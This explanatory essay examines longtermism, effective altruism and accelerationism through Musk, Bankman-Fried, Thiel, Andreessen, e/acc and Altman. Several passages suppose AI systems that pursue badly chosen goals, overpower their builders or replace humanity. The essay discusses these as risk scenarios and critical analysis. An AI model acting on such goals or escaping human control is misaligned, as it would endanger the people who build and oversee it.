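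The paper's title has caused some confusion. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Astronomical waste*, longtermists who use the phrase usually mean what is lost if humanity never expands into space or does so badly, whereas the paper's title refers to what is lost if it expands late. A profile of Musk in the Deccan Herald, published as he left the US government in 2025, quoted the ten trillion lives lost per second but left out the ten million years, and described the calculations as a case for colonising space.

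### Does building AI fast follow from the paper Musk praised?

On 24 May 2022, Musk retweeted a post that linked to "Astronomical Waste" and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written". Two months later in Salon, Torres correctly attributed those words to the original poster, and admitted that not every retweet is an endorsement but thought this one looked like it. That seems fair, since Musk had also recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But the retweet doesn't show whether Musk was more impressed by the paper's argument about the losses from delay or by the priority it gives to safety.

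The choice matters greatly for AI. If cutting risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, then arriving a year sooner justifies only about a one-in-a-billion increase in risk. The Deccan Herald reported that in 2025 Musk put the chance that killer robots would annihilate humanity at 20%. By Bostrom's figures, it would be worth waiting a century to cut that to 19.99999%. Nobody can estimate risk that precisely, but a person who accepted the paper and believed the 20% figure would slow AI down if that made it even slightly safer.

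Musk could argue in his defence that other companies will build powerful AI whatever he does, so holding back his own company, xAI, might only leave the technology to people he considers more careless. That reasoning is consistent with Bostrom's argument if xAI lowers the total risk, but Bostrom's argument doesn't support haste for its own sake.

A better philosophical case for speed requires giving up the longtermist premise. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, failing to create trillions of extra people is no loss. If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction cuts about 40 years off each existing life, which is a huge disaster but comparable to poverty and disease. But if advanced technology might let some people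 alive today live for thousands of years, speed becomes important, because people who die of old age before it arrives lose those extra years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He takes a person-affecting stance, judging the choice by the interests of existing people, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes in his preface to the online version that he has set aside the perspective of minimising existential risk, and he told critics that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct overall.

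So Bostrom has published a case for moving quickly, but it differs from the one in the paper Musk shared. Musk could adopt it, but it would fit poorly with his usual talk of a duty to keep the "light of consciousness" burning, which concerns the survival of consciousness rather than the lifespans of people now alive.

### What else has Musk endorsed?

On 2 August 2022, Musk shared the announcement of MacAskill's book and added, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The announcement contained MacAskill's modest definition of longtermism, so that is the version we can most safely say Musk endorsed. His post mentioned neither charities nor evidence, and a person can care about the distant future without comparing charities by evidence, but The Conversation took the remark to be about MacAskill's effective altruism.

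In another remark, quoted by Truthdig, Musk comes closer to a full moral theory, saying that what matters is "maximizing cumulative civilizational net happiness over time". This is almost a definition of total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total happiness there will ever be, minus the suffering. If Musk meant it literally, he accepts more than MacAskill asks his readers to accept.

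Musk's other statements cast doubt on a literal reading of his endorsement. In a TED interview that Salon quotes, he described his driving philosophy as expanding "the scope and scale of consciousness", both biological and digital, in order to understand the universe. That makes consciousness a means to knowledge. Someone who mainly wanted to understand the universe might tolerate a brilliant but miserable civilisation, which a utilitarian would consider a disaster.

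By January 2026, Musk was saying that the goal of all his companies was to "maximize the probability that civilization has a great future" (World Economic Forum, 2026). This closely resembles Bostrom's advice to maximise the probability that humanity eventually settles space. But wanting civilisation to do well is compatible with almost any moral theory, and chief executives tend to say their companies are good for humanity.

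According to Gizmodo, Musk also suggested that AI should increase "neurotransmitter tonnage", which Gizmodo took to mean the total amount of human consciousness or satisfaction. He predicted that an AI that failed to do so would be unable to pay for its computing power. This departs from longtermism altogether, because future generations can't buy anything today, so a market will tend to reward an AI for satisfying present customers. Much of the case for longtermism as a moral view rests on the fact that people who don't exist yet can't spend money or vote.

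Some evidence suggests that Musk's concern affects how he uses his money. He gave about $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which passed some of it on to Bostrom's institute at Oxford, the Deccan Herald reports. In a 2017 email to a Tesla lawyer, he wrote that he wanted a larger pay package only to put as much as possible towards "minimizing existential risk", by spending it on Mars. The donation is better evidence than the email, in which Musk borrowed Bostrom's goal but was also justifying a pay package for himself, later valued at $55.8 billion.

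Critics count Musk's attraction to longtermism against the theory. A New Republic review, *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, calls his comment on MacAskill's book typically self-regarding, and the New Statesman (2022) argued that the theory has little to offer anyone outside the elite. The second claim is hard to reconcile with longtermism's usual priorities, such as preventing pandemics, which would help the poor at least as much as the rich. The critics make a stronger point when they say that longtermism can flatter a billionaire by letting him describe his existing projects as the most important in the world.

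### What do longtermists say about Musk?

Longtermists disagree about Musk, and some have spoken about him differently since he helped cut US foreign aid in 2025. In the Deccan Herald profile, MacAskill said that longtermism "isn't about ignoring present-day suffering in favor of speculative futures". He added that the best way to protect the future was to maintain international cooperation on global risks, and that dismantling the institutions responsible for that cooperation did the opposite.

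This is a good reply on cooperation. If pandemics and war threaten the future, a longtermist should want governments that can work together against them. The remark about present suffering is true of MacAskill's modest definition but less reassuring about strong longtermism, which would usually give present suffering much less weight than the far future. Even under strong longtermism, to justify cutting aid Musk would have to show that the cuts helped the far future, and saving money on medicine doesn't do that by itself.

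Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine helped to inspire effective altruism, said that anyone "altruistic at all" would have paid more attention to the effect on hundreds of millions of people. Bostrom took no credit for Musk's outlook and thought Musk reached his own conclusions rather than following any school of thought.

Others have defended Musk. Tegmark said that Musk "makes money now and spends it on making the long-term future good", although people could quibble about his methods and politics. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to work with Yudkowsky on AI safety, has many disagreements with Musk but believes he "feels it in his bones" that AI could end humanity. Such sincerity is compatible with Bostrom's description, because Musk can fear extinction, want humanity to spread through space and enjoy a book about longtermism while getting very little of his thinking from philosophers.

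In March 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce Musk to Bankman-Fried because Bankman-Fried might want to help buy Twitter, according to text messages that emerged in Twitter's lawsuit against Musk. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill said he did and described him as very dedicated to humanity's long-term future.

### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

MacAskill had reason to think so. 80,000 Hours (2022), a careers organisation within effective altruism, described Bankman-Fried on its podcast as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. In 2016 he had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income, and he said he had gone into business mainly to make money for good causes. His companies' investment in Anthropic came from the same fortune. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher whose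 2013 thesis was one of the founding works of longtermism, headed his foundation. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) quotes the thesis's starting point, that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, which makes the expected value of the future "astronomically great".

Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen in January 2022 that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, meaning that he wanted the greatest total happiness (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Conversations with Tyler). Cowen suggested that society could replace people cheaply by encouraging births, so it shouldn't spend much on extending lives. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said this was why life-extension research didn't appeal to him much. His answer fits well with Torres's complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers. But it also makes him an unusual TESCREAList,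 since most transhumanists would rank longer life among their highest priorities.

Cowen then asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said yes, adding that he felt very strongly about it. A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Cowen next described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

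Bankman-Fried accepted the game as a pure hypothetical but never gave a plain yes. He wanted to know that the two Earths wouldn't interact, because humanity might eventually have settled the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could be sure of the odds. When Cowen said that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence", which can reasonably be read as a defence of continuing to play.

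The arithmetic is simple. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected value, in Earths | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every bet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26% | 4 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 100 | 7.24 | About 6 in 10<sup>30</sup> | About 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anyone is still alive is about one in 840. Someone who strictly maximises expected value has the same reason to play the eleventh round as the first. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything, even though each bet raises the expected value.

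Under the kind of calculation Bostrom used, a risk-neutral utilitarian should accept Cowen's game if winning doubles everything valuable. The game adds 49 percentage points of existential risk, which Bostrom's rule "minimise existential risk" appears to forbid. But he reached that rule by comparing safety with the very small gain from progressing a few years faster, not with a whole extra world. Longtermists who want to refuse the game need another principle, such as extra concern about the worst outcomes or a limit on how much value can count.

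Bankman-Fried applied similar reasoning to money. He told 80,000 Hours that more good is always more good, and guessed that philanthropists could use at least $100 billion before running short of worthwhile things to fund. He therefore thought a donor should try "to hit home runs". Before starting FTX, he put its chances of success at about 20%, the highest estimate in his company, and went ahead because the possible profits were so large.

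The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. The episode's original introduction went further, saying that someone choosing between a certain $1 billion for charity and a 10% chance of $15 billion should take the gamble, because its expected value was $1.5 billion. It also called Bankman-Fried's approach totally rational.

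A charitable donor does have less reason than a private investor to worry about losing money. But charities need to pay salaries every month, and when one person supplies much of a movement's money, his bankruptcy hurts the movement more than an equal gain would help it. Bankman-Fried told Wiblin that there was less than a 10% chance he would end up giving away under $1 billion, but FTX collapsed within the year.

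Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, talked the same way. *Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong*, an essay that partly defends his attitude to risk, quotes a blog in which she endorsed "double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage" and called people who turned down such gambles "lame and not EAs". In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Sarah Constantin rejects the coin flips but still favors calculated risks and big ambitions. She also reports the writer Vipul Naik's view that effective altruists had put too much pressure on young people to take risks such as starting companies.

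### Had longtermist philosophers already rejected his reasoning?

Longtermist philosophers, including Beckstead, had written about the danger of following expected value too far. In the 2021 working paper *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a dying person who trades a guaranteed extra year of life for a ticket that offers a far longer life at slightly worse odds, then keeps trading each ticket for another on similar terms. Each trade looks sensible, but the person ends up with almost no chance of surviving.

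Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risk has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast. A timid theory recommends passing up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The third kind rejects the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas neither recommend recklessness nor show that it is a mistake, and some philosophers in the field have defended it under the name "fanaticism".

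Greaves and MacAskill reply that the probabilities in their argument may not be small enough for the problem to arise, at least when a whole society is deciding. A one-in-a-thousand cut in the risk of extinction would be well worth having on many cautious theories. Cowen's game is much harder to defend on those theories, because it risks everything that exists for an average gain of 2%.

MacAskill himself has been willing to entertain strange conclusions. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, Cowen asked him whether people should perhaps spend a lot of time destroying nature if it contains more suffering than happiness. MacAskill called that "a possible implication". Brennan thinks that when Torres attacks such thought experiments, he is really attacking analytic moral philosophy, whose practitioners have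 always tested theories on bizarre cases. That seems right about philosophy in the classroom, but Bankman-Fried is a harder example for Brennan because he also ran a company.

Longtermists had warned against breaking moral rules for good ends before FTX failed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord told people working on existential risk never to act without integrity, even when the stakes were immense and others were slow to act. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* that calculations used to justify harmful acts by their good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when it would produce the best outcome. In November 2022, MacAskill cited these passages and said that Bankman-Fried had not listened if he had misused customers' money.

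80,000 Hours added a note to its interview the same month. It had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example of an ambitious career and now wrote, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." MacAskill discussed Bankman-Fried again in April 2024 on the Making Sense episode *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism*, where he and the host, Sam Harris, also talked about possible problems with focusing on long-term outcomes.

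Bankman-Fried's motives remain unclear. In messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, days after FTX went bankrupt, he agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, though he said that wasn't all of it. At his trial in 2023, Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried considered rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" incompatible with utilitarianism, and thought the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. The messages suggest that longtermism was mainly good publicity for him, while Ellison's account suggests that he believed a version of the theory without its moral constraints.

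Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors and had an interest in blaming Bankman-Fried, but her account fits better with what he said when he had nothing to excuse. She also testified that he had talked about being willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world. Judge Lewis Kaplan cited this when he sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison in March 2024. That month, Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reprinted the exchange about the two Earths in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

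None of this means that longtermism endorses fraud. A donor can use expected value to decide which bets to take with his own money, but FTX's customers had never agreed to gamble their deposits. Torres asks in Truthdig what could be off limits if the goal is a future of astronomical value. Theft can be off limits for Greaves and MacAskill, because their argument about what people ought to do applies only where no serious moral constraint stands in the way.

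A pure utilitarian like Bankman-Fried can't give that answer so easily. He can say that stealing usually backfires, that thieves overestimate their chances of getting away with it, and that a scandal would harm the causes he cares about. Those are good reasons to follow the rule, but they all depend on predictions, and someone who trusts his own predictions enough may decide that he is the exception. Longtermism neither requires nor rules out this kind of utilitarianism, and its philosophers had spent years explaining how much might be at stake.

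## What do Thiel and Andreessen share with the safety researchers they attack?

Thiel and Andreessen both regard effective altruism as a menace, but they want several of the same things as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, including much longer lives and people living on other planets. The two investors reject the researchers' warnings for different reasons. Andreessen thinks the danger from AI is imaginary, while Thiel thinks it may be real but is more afraid of the measures meant to prevent it.

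### Thiel's argument about the Antichrist

In autumn 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the false messiah who, in much Christian tradition, rules the world shortly before it ends. According to recordings quoted by Gizmodo, he said the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century but would today be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, whose institute he once funded, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

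Thiel starts from the prophecy that one ruler will take over the whole world, and asks how anyone could do it in a single lifetime. He answers that a leader who talked "about Armageddon non-stop", as Reason quotes him, might frighten people into accepting a government they would otherwise resist. People fear nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, and all three seem to call for worldwide control, because a ban in one country achieves little if the work continues in another. But a government that could stop dangerous research everywhere could also stop anything else it disliked, and nobody could emigrate to escape it. Thiel takes the slogan for such a government, "peace and safety", from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

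*Voyages to the End of the World*, by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, makes the same argument through fiction. Their clearest example is *Watchmen*, Alan Moore's 1980s comic, in which a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers with a fake alien so that the United States and the Soviet Union will unite against it. They prefer *One Piece*, a Japanese manga in which a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses lost technology. Thiel and Wolfe rephrase "One World or None?", the title of a 1946 propaganda film about atomic weapons, as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answer "Neither".

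Thiel and Wolfe instead offer a prayer for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". This is the weakest part of the essay, because Yudkowsky argues that one of the new technologies will kill everyone, and they don't explain how a country could survive such a technology without controlling it.

In his interviews, Thiel makes a more practical argument that doesn't depend on his ideas about the Antichrist. He says that people should take the apocalyptic fears about AI seriously, but that a society without growth is even more dangerous. If the economy stops growing, people can get richer only at each other's expense, so he expects politics to become nastier and more authoritarian. He believes progress has slowed almost everywhere outside computing, so stopping AI would remove one of the few remaining sources of growth. He also points out that other countries often defer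 to American regulators on drugs and nuclear reactors, which lets a national agency hold back a technology almost everywhere.

The second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appeared in First Things in July 2026. It is mainly about Pope Benedict XVI, who Thiel says believed he was living at the end of time. In the long extracts printed in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel suggests that Benedict saw something of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian who hoped a shared global ethic would bring peace between religions and so between nations. AI doesn't come up in those extracts, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reads the essay as a description of the people who want to regulate technology and the climate. That reading fits the lectures better than it fits the passages about Küng.

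Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel. This is a good reason to suspect Thiel's motives, but it doesn't refute him, since he could own shares in a surveillance company and still be right about world government. Lichtenberg's better objection is that if the people who want AI regulation are serving the Antichrist, even unwittingly, there is no point in discussing whether a particular rule is good.

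Thiel's own companies also complicate the theory. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that Palantir's surveillance technology might be useful to the Antichrist. In the lectures, Thiel admitted that companies such as PayPal and Palantir "get partially co-opted", according to transcripts published in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’* A world government would need to monitor its subjects, and Palantir's products would be at least as useful for that as Yudkowsky's essays.

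### Do the researchers want a world government?

Thiel told his audience that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "argue for world government to stop science". He has also said that the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, even as an effective altruist. In his Nashville lectures in autumn 2026, he said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

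The charge exaggerates Yudkowsky's position. He wants governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence, and to use force if necessary to uphold the agreement. That would require intrusive inspections and extensive cooperation between rival powers, but countries can ban one technology by treaty without merging into a single state. He also doesn't want to stop all science, and favors research into making humans more intelligent, for example.

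Thiel has a stronger case against Bostrom. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagined a discovery that would let a few people easily destroy civilisation, and considered whether only very extensive surveillance and effective global governance could prevent this. He recommended neither, because a powerful world government would also be dangerous. So Bostrom had already considered the choice that worries Thiel, and treated both sides as serious risks.

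The biblical part of the argument is also open to challenge. Most commentators take the words "peace and safety" to describe people who feel secure just before disaster strikes. On that reading, the verse better fits an investor who assures the public that AI is harmless than a researcher who says it will kill them. The Nerd Reich quotes Yudkowsky's reply that authorities from several denominations had found Thiel's views incompatible with "conventional Christian belief".

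### Should the human race survive?

In June 2025, Douthat asked Thiel about people who see AI as a route to a successor species, or to a merger of mind and machine. He asked Thiel to confirm that he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it. Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* reports that Thiel said "Yes" when Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive.

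Many people took Thiel's pause as a confession. A sympathetic columnist, in WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, thought it obvious that Thiel wants humanity to survive, and connected the hesitation to his belief that people will give up their freedom if they are frightened enough. The pause is poor evidence either way, and what Thiel said next is more informative. He described the transhumanist ideal as changing the natural human body into an immortal one, and added that orthodox Christians want a greater change because they want the soul transformed as well.

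Torres accepts that Thiel hopes to keep his body rather than become a digital copy, and Thiel's remarks to Douthat about religion also suggest this. In a passage quoted by CBMW (2025), Thiel argued that science could compete with Christianity only if it also promised a physical resurrection. He recalled that around 1999 or 2000, PayPal took its whole staff to a "freezing party", where a company sold cryonics, the practice of preserving bodies or heads at low temperatures in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

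Yudkowsky has urged people to sign up for cryonics since at least 2008. He and Thiel therefore agree that death is an engineering problem and that a person frozen after death might still be saved, ideas most people would find far stranger than AI regulation. On this point, Torres seems right to describe the dispute as a family quarrel.

### Andreessen's case for speed

Andreessen made his case in two pieces in 2023. In "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June, he called AI quite possibly the best thing our civilisation has ever created, at least on a par with electricity and microchips. He expects it to give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a brilliant assistant. He dismisses the idea that it might decide to kill us as a category error, because he sees AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, no more likely to come to life than a toaster.

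Andreessen's case rests mainly on comparing AI to a toaster, which doesn't answer the main worry. A chess program isn't alive and presumably has no desires, but it still makes moves that protect its king when an opponent attacks. Researchers such as Yudkowsky fear a system that pursues a badly chosen goal with the same persistence and far greater ability. Whether engineers can reliably choose the goal is a technical question that doesn't depend on whether the machine is alive.

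Andreessen also tries to explain why people believe the warnings. He borrows an old story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol while bootleggers profited from the ban. In his view, the Baptists of AI really fear disaster, while the bootleggers are chief executives who hope that strict rules will keep out smaller competitors. Gebru and Torres also think that talk of extinction can serve a company's interests, but they draw the opposite conclusion from Andreessen about regulation.

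Andreessen (2023) is much angrier in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October. He writes that society has suffered six decades of "mass demoralization" under various names, and he lists "existential risk" first, ahead of "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He adds that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", which is considerably milder than calling someone a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

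Andreessen's manifesto uses the phrase "We believe" 113 times in 5,200 words (Fortune, 2023). He believes AI is a "philosopher's stone" that can cure illnesses and stop pandemics, so slowing it down will cost lives. If people die because AI that could have saved them was held back, he calls that a form of murder.

Campaigners for a pause should concede the first half of that argument. If AI can cure diseases, people will die during any delay who could have been saved. But those deaths have to be weighed against the risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of roughly eight billion. Even on the very generous assumption that AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75% of everyone alive. If we count only the lives of people already born, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75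 percentage points. Andreessen can ignore this comparison only because he puts the risk at roughly zero.

In his 2026 argument for developing AI quickly, Bostrom also counts the people who will die while they wait for it, but he allows for a large risk of catastrophe. Andreessen is similarly enthusiastic about speed because he denies that there is much risk to weigh against it.

A critical commentary in Fortune (2023) objected that risk management and tech ethics needn't stop people from becoming what Andreessen calls "technological supermen", because such ideas could help them decide how to get there. Many transhumanists would agree. Bostrom, for example, has spent much of his career arguing that humanity should become something greater and should be very careful in doing so.

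### Did Andreessen mean it when he called himself a TESCREAList?

Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, probably to tease Gebru and Torres by adopting their insult. He can't have meant that he accepts the whole bundle, since existential risk, the longtermists' chief concern, comes first on his list of bad ideas.

But people often adopt an insult because they like part of what it describes. In a passage of the manifesto quoted by AI for Less Suffering, Andreessen writes that the population could easily grow to 50 billion and then far beyond that "as we ultimately settle other planets", which an Extropian of the 1990s would have welcomed. The manifesto is therefore much better evidence than the profile that he is a transhumanist of some kind, but neither is good evidence that he is a longtermist. The Conversation also reports that he calls himself an "accelerationist", and he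 seems to use that name in earnest.

### The "apocalypse cult" post

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a man the same day (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). A second attack, with gunfire, followed within three days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels*, reports that the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI.

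Andreessen responded with a post about an "apocalypse cult". He said those who spread its beliefs bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, according to The AI Daily Brief. The suspect in the first attack had apparently followed PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The Decoder (2026) reports that the group's moderators had warned him about an ambiguous message, and banned him after the attack. PauseAI says it uses only nonviolent methods, and that people with no peaceful way to express their fears are more likely to act alone.

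The legal half of Andreessen's claim is weak. American law generally protects speech unless the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed, and a prediction that AI will kill everyone falls far short of that standard.

The moral half is harder to dismiss. The AI Daily Brief describes an essay in which Jordan Shatal asks how people who really expect extinction can justify only writing articles. One answer is that violence wouldn't help. An attack on one chief executive would leave every rival company free to carry on and make the law Yudkowsky wants harder to pass. This answer depends on predicting consequences, so campaigners also need the simpler rule that they may not attack people, whatever the stakes.

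If Andreessen's principle is sound, it applies to Thiel too. Someone who literally believed that a named researcher was helping the Antichrist take over the world might also decide that writing articles was not enough.

### What e/acc's founders say about biological humans

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among a few pseudonymous Twitter users, including "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord". Its name parodies effective altruism. In December 2023, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google before founding Extropic, which designs AI chips. Andreessen put both pseudonyms at the top of the list of "patron saints" in his manifesto.

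The founders base their case on thermodynamics. They argue that living things survive by capturing energy and using it to maintain and copy themselves. Civilisations do the same on a larger scale, and more intelligent ones find more energy. Verdon and his allies conclude that the universe favours the growth of intelligence, and that people should help it along by building AI and leaving markets free. They call this following the "will of the universe".

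The conclusion doesn't follow from the physics. Even if matter does tend to organise itself in ways that use more energy, that doesn't make the tendency good. Cancers also capture energy and grow, and doctors are right to stop them.

In their 2022 statement of principles, e/acc's founders say they have no particular allegiance to biology as the basis for intelligence and life, and present this as a difference from transhumanism. Religion News Service quoted a stronger line from an early e/acc website, about having "no affinity for biological humans". Someone with no affinity for humans needn't wish them harm, but if the founders also want nobody to slow AI down, they have little reason to object to it replacing us.

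Andreessen doesn't follow them this far. In the manifesto, he says technology and markets together serve people and may be the most pro-human thing there is. His supermen are still human, and so are the 50 billion people he hopes for. His praise for e/acc is good evidence that he likes its politics but weak evidence that he shares its indifference to biology.

### Where the investors and the researchers agree

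The table compares the two investors with Yudkowsky, the researcher furthest from them on policy.

| Question | Thiel | Andreessen | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| How powerful will AI become? | About as important as the internet was in the late 1990s | At least as important as electricity, but always a tool | Far more capable than humanity, and beyond its control |
| How likely is a catastrophe? | Takes the fear seriously but gives no figure | Dismisses extinction by AI as a category error | Nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods |
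| Should governments regulate AI? | No, because regulation leads to stagnation | Existing laws are mostly enough | They should stop the most dangerous work altogether |
| Should countries agree on limits? | No, because such agreements lead towards a world state | No, because the West has to stay ahead of China | Yes, and they should enforce them |
| What future do they hope for? | Immortal bodies and a return to rapid progress | A vastly larger population that settles other planets | Much longer lives and a civilisation that reaches the stars |

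Thiel, Andreessen and Yudkowsky agree most on the last row. None of them thinks that humanity should stay as it is. Thiel has complained that people who still talk about lunar holidays and exploring the solar system now sound as if they come from another planet, and Yudkowsky might well share his disappointment. On the other four questions, each investor disagrees with Yudkowsky, and on the first two the investors also disagree with each other.

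Thiel expects only modest effects from AI. He told Douthat that it was more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and he wasn't sure it would be enough to end the stagnation he worries about. He argues that there have always been plenty of clever people, and that progress has stalled for other reasons, such as a culture that punishes eccentric ideas. If he is right, Andreessen overestimates the good that more intelligence would do, and Yudkowsky overestimates the harm.

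Thiel is now more extreme on regulation than many of the people who build AI. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to develop new AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Tuddenham reports that Altman and Musk publicly backed him. Support for slowing AI therefore now comes from some of the people who profit from it, as well as from people who only study it.

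The AI industry is also funding opposing sides in the 2026 US elections. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards on AI.

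The first figure is a pledge and the second is a single gift, so we can't tell from them how much each side ended up spending. We can tell that both sides could draw on money from the AI industry. But Anthropic's donation didn't come from Yudkowsky, who wants companies like Anthropic to stop, and Brockman's didn't come from Thiel.

### Is the quarrel about timing or about what AI is?

Torres thinks accelerationists and effective altruists disagree mainly about timing, while Brennan thinks Andreessen and the researchers disagree about what AI is. One way to test these accounts is to ask what would happen if each person they describe changed their mind about the facts.

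Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI can be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky describes, and their argument about timing follows from that. If Andreessen came to believe that AI systems could pursue goals of their own and overpower the people who built them, his toaster argument would fail, and his concern about preventable deaths would become a reason for caution. If Yudkowsky became convinced that AI would always be a harmless tool, he would have little reason to delay cures for cancer and old age, and might sound rather like Andreessen. This supports Brennan, although Andreessen's comparison with electricity suggests that he expects more of AI than Brennan's comparison with the internet implies.

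Thiel fits both accounts less well. He already grants that the danger might be real, so persuading him of it wouldn't settle much. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an uncontrollable AI would be worse than an inescapable government. If Thiel came to expect a machine as powerful as the one Yudkowsky describes, he might not want to hurry towards it either. He has said that a future dominated by one technology in the hands of a few companies would be uncomfortably centralised.

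The founders of e/acc come closest to wanting the same future as the safety researchers, only sooner, because they do expect machines to surpass us. But Yudkowsky wants human beings, or people who were once human, to be there when civilisation reaches the stars. If the founders really don't mind whether we are there, delaying AI wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

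## What do the leaders of AI companies say they are building, and why?

Lab leaders matter more to the TESCREAL thesis than investors such as Thiel and Andreessen, because they decide what their companies build. The best known are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, xAI founder Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft AI. All six say they are working towards AGI or superintelligence and want people to benefit from it. They disagree about how likely it is to go wrong and whether humans should stay as they are.

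### Altman on merging with machines

In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman argued that people and machines had already begun to merge, because phones direct what we do and search engines determine what we think. He predicted that we would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants". He guessed that humanity could either become a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system.) He thought a merge was probably our best hope, because two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.

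Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes this passage as evidence that Altman's utopia would involve the complete disappearance of humanity. That misreads the sentence about the bootloader, since Altman presents fading away as the alternative to a successful merge. But the critics have a point about the merge itself, because if our descendants are designed minds joined to computers, people like us might still die out, only more gently. Altman's idea of a merge was very loose. He thought it might mean electrodes in the brain, or just that we all become close friends with a chatbot.

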